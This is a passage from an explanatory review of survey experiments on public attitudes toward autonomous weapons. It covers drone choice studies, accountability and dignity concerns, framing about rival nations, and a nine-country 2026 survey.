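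Requiring respondents to choose between two drones that both protected the troops avoided two problems with the 2016 experiment. Respondents didn't have to accept autonomy to keep soldiers safe, and a dislike of weapons in general gave them no reason to prefer one drone over the other.

The first of five groups, the baseline, read nothing about the size of the risk to civilians. The second read that the two drones had posed equal risk in past operations, the third that the remote-controlled drone had posed a modestly higher risk, and the fourth that it had posed a much higher risk. The fifth read the equal-risk version plus a passage about accountability.

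The paper reports differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who made it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. At baseline, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. The equal-risk group had an odds ratio of 2.0 against the baseline, so its odds were about 0.15. At those odds, 15 people chose the autonomous drone for every 100 who chose the piloted one, or 13% of the group.

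| Risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not stated (baseline) | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | roughly 13% |
| Modestly higher with the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | roughly 61% |
| Much higher with the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 (could be chance) | roughly 66% |

The 7% comes from the paper, and the other shares are calculated from its odds ratios. The share of people choosing the autonomous drone increased a little under fivefold, from 13% to 61%, not tenfold as the odds ratio of ten might suggest.

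The shift is still very large for a modest difference in risk, and it resembles the nuclear experiment, in which a small military advantage swayed many people. When the drones posed equal risk to civilians, about 87% of respondents wanted the human pilot. That shows how common the preference was but not how strong, because even a slight preference decides a choice between otherwise equal options. For about half of respondents, a modest difference in civilian risk outweighed this preference.

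About a third of respondents chose the human pilot even after reading that this put civilians at much greater risk. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The rest are the most likely to object to autonomy on principle. Widening the safety gap moved few, if any, of them, which fits this reading.

The researchers also asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to estimate the risks. On average, respondents put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. So people who get a plain question about autonomous weapons mostly assume the weapons make more mistakes. This belief still appears to be common. In ITIF's *2026 AI Public Opinion Memo*, 75% of Americans said AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

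Rosendorf and his co-authors suggest that fear of accidents may be one of the main reasons for the baseline aversion, but the results from their equal-risk group cast some doubt on this. If that fear explained most of the aversion, telling people that the risks were equal should have removed most of it, yet support for the autonomous drone rose only from 7% to about 13%. People in the sample of 300 who thought the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot. A safety advantage can evidently outweigh people's reasons for wanting a human in control, but this doesn't show that they wanted one because of safety.

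Like Horowitz, the researchers did not tell any group that the autonomous weapon was worse. This matters less here, since most people assumed it was worse without being told.

### Accountability and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. The experiment tested whether this worries the public by telling the fifth group that officers in the chain of command had to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This had no detectable effect on how many people chose the autonomous drone, compared with the equal-risk group that did not read the passage.

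The passage may have been too weak to reassure anyone. But in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and those who said so were no less likely to choose the drone. Respondents in the main experiment also rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice in their own words, whereas over half of opponents in the Ipsos polls picked unaccountability from a list of reasons. People seem to agree with this objection when a pollster offers it, but it seems to have little to do with what they choose.

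In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative American sample, varying a drone's autonomy. As autonomy increased, respondents blamed the drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians, which gives the critics some support.

Zwald and colleagues also found that autonomy had little effect on people's trust in a system's reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates of 55% and 37%. The question format may explain part of the discrepancy, since asking people to estimate the risks of two drones in the same survey encourages them to look for a difference.

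The evidence on human dignity is weaker because it is correlational rather than experimental. A month after the drone experiment, 836 of the 999 respondents answered three more questions: whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People with high combined scores were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone. But the statement that only humans should kill humans comes close to restating opposition to autonomous weapons, so some of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. Respondents also seemed to set aside concern about dignity when the piloted drone was riskier for civilians.

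In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone controlled by a person and one controlled by a computer program, though 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Many people evidently have a moral objection to machines that kill, but few of them describe it in terms of dignity, as campaigners and philosophers do.

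*Algorithmic Aversion* ends by warning supporters of a ban that public backing may not last if autonomous weapons become better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. It advises campaigners to combine arguments about accidents with arguments that automated killing is wrong in itself, because better technology can address only the arguments about accidents.

### Other countries and other enemies

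The American sample and the terrorist enemy may both have made the results unusual. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, now with Anja Dahlmann, therefore preregistered a new experiment, recording their plan before they collected data, and ran it in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment, reported in *Mind over Metal*, varied both the information about targeting risk and the enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

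PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of the study, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The type of enemy had no significant effect, so using Boko Haram in the earlier story probably did not inflate support by much. The similar responses also partly meet Horowitz's request for evidence from outside the United States, since they show that opinion depends on context in at least three other countries, including China.

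### Moral views that depend on outcomes

The 2016 experiment had left open whether the people who changed sides held a moral view to begin with. In *Morally Opposed*, published in its final form in 2026, Horowitz and Sarah Maxey of Loyola University Chicago separate two questions that the earlier argument had conflated: whether a person's attitude is a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the nature of the weapon or the consequences of using it.

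Combining the two gives four kinds of reasoning. In a 2020 draft, Horowitz and Maxey called the types moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skeptics. The draft defined its categories a little differently, but the names fit the later scheme roughly like this:

| | Concerned with the weapon itself | Concerned with results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral conviction | Moral instinct: a machine should never decide to kill | Moral outcome: the weapon is wrong if it kills more civilians |
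| No moral conviction | Technology skeptic: distrusts robots of any kind | Operational outcome: the weapon is a bad idea if it does not work |

Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American academic survey. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

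This suggests that some people who changed sides in 2016 were applying a settled moral view to new information. That counts against Carpenter's charge that Horowitz had asked people to set aside their consciences. It also counts against treating every shift as a sign that opinion had never settled, which was part of Horowitz's case for caution in 2016.

Together with the drone experiment, the findings also suggest that civilian deaths, which the 2016 frames left out, are among the most important considerations.

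### When rivals build the weapons

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans whether they supported their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed this and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in support and 32% opposed. The headline of Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other nations in general.

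The 2018 Brookings poll of internet users on AI for warfare had found almost the same shift. As support rose, opposition fell from 39% to 25%. In both surveys the share with no opinion barely changed, so on balance the extra support came from people who would otherwise have said they were opposed.

Gallup's summary overstates the finding by describing support as "conditional on other nations' developing them first", since 39% were in support without that condition. Most Americans would also find that condition easy to believe, because 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades.

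Asking about rivals straight after a general question can also prompt people to change their answer. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested the effect of other countries' weapons programmes through an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that either rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for them. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to a taboo weapon. The result for allies fits that explanation less well, because an ally's weapons are not normally a threat. Some respondents may have wanted their country to keep up with its allies, or taken the allies' programmes as a sign that such weapons were acceptable.

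*AI on the Battlefield?* also reports that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. A person can want their country to match its rivals' weapons and still prefer that nobody had them. This finding should encourage campaigners, because a treaty would restrain the rivals too.

A University of Maryland survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents read arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that a ban could give enemies an advantage. The arguments for a treaty convinced 74–81%. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the parties. Because respondents read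 both sides, the survey is better evidence than the 2016 experiment of what Americans might think after a debate. But the treaty in the survey would bind every country that joined, and many of the same people might oppose a ban that bound only the United States.

### Nine countries in 2026

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the broadest recent survey, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate each of six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. This fully autonomous use of lethal force received the lowest average rating in every country.

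| Country | Average for all six uses | Fully autonomous lethal force | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
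| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the correct midpoint is 4. The error does not change the main result, because Britain's 3.89 is the only rating of autonomous lethal force below 4, and the paper already describes it as below the midpoint.

Even the least acceptable use received an average rating that leaned slightly towards "appropriate" in eight of the nine countries, whereas the Ipsos polls found 61% opposition. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Jungherr and colleagues point out that their question describes a defensive system. It also mentions enemy units but not civilians, so it is closer to Horowitz's frame about protecting ships and bases than to a plain question about using autonomous weapons in war.

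The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the ratings. In most of the countries, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was above 6 out of 7, yet the same samples gave a middling or better rating to a machine that comes very close to doing so. Some respondents may have pictured the system destroying missiles or vehicles rather than people. Others probably hold the principle but make an exception for defence. Similarly, American respondents in 2026 were more willing to endorse human judgment in general than to rule out autonomous weapons in every case.

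Opposition on principle was associated with somewhat lower support. The survey measured it by combining the statement about life and death with two others. Respondents who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more opposed on principle rated autonomous lethal force 0.17 points lower, other things being equal. Those who were one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits to society rated it 0.74 points higher. These correlations do not show that optimism about AI causes people to accept the weapons, but they suggest that views of autonomous weapons could change with people's everyday experience of AI, whatever happens on the battlefield.

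People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military uses, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may want their country to have a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it. That would fit the Gallup result, but the correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to most questions.

Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and the share who did so for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Horowitz warned in 2016 that many people have no settled view of these weapons, and that still seems to be true in some countries. Respondents who rated none of the uses also tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle, so the averages in the table probably somewhat overstate public acceptance.
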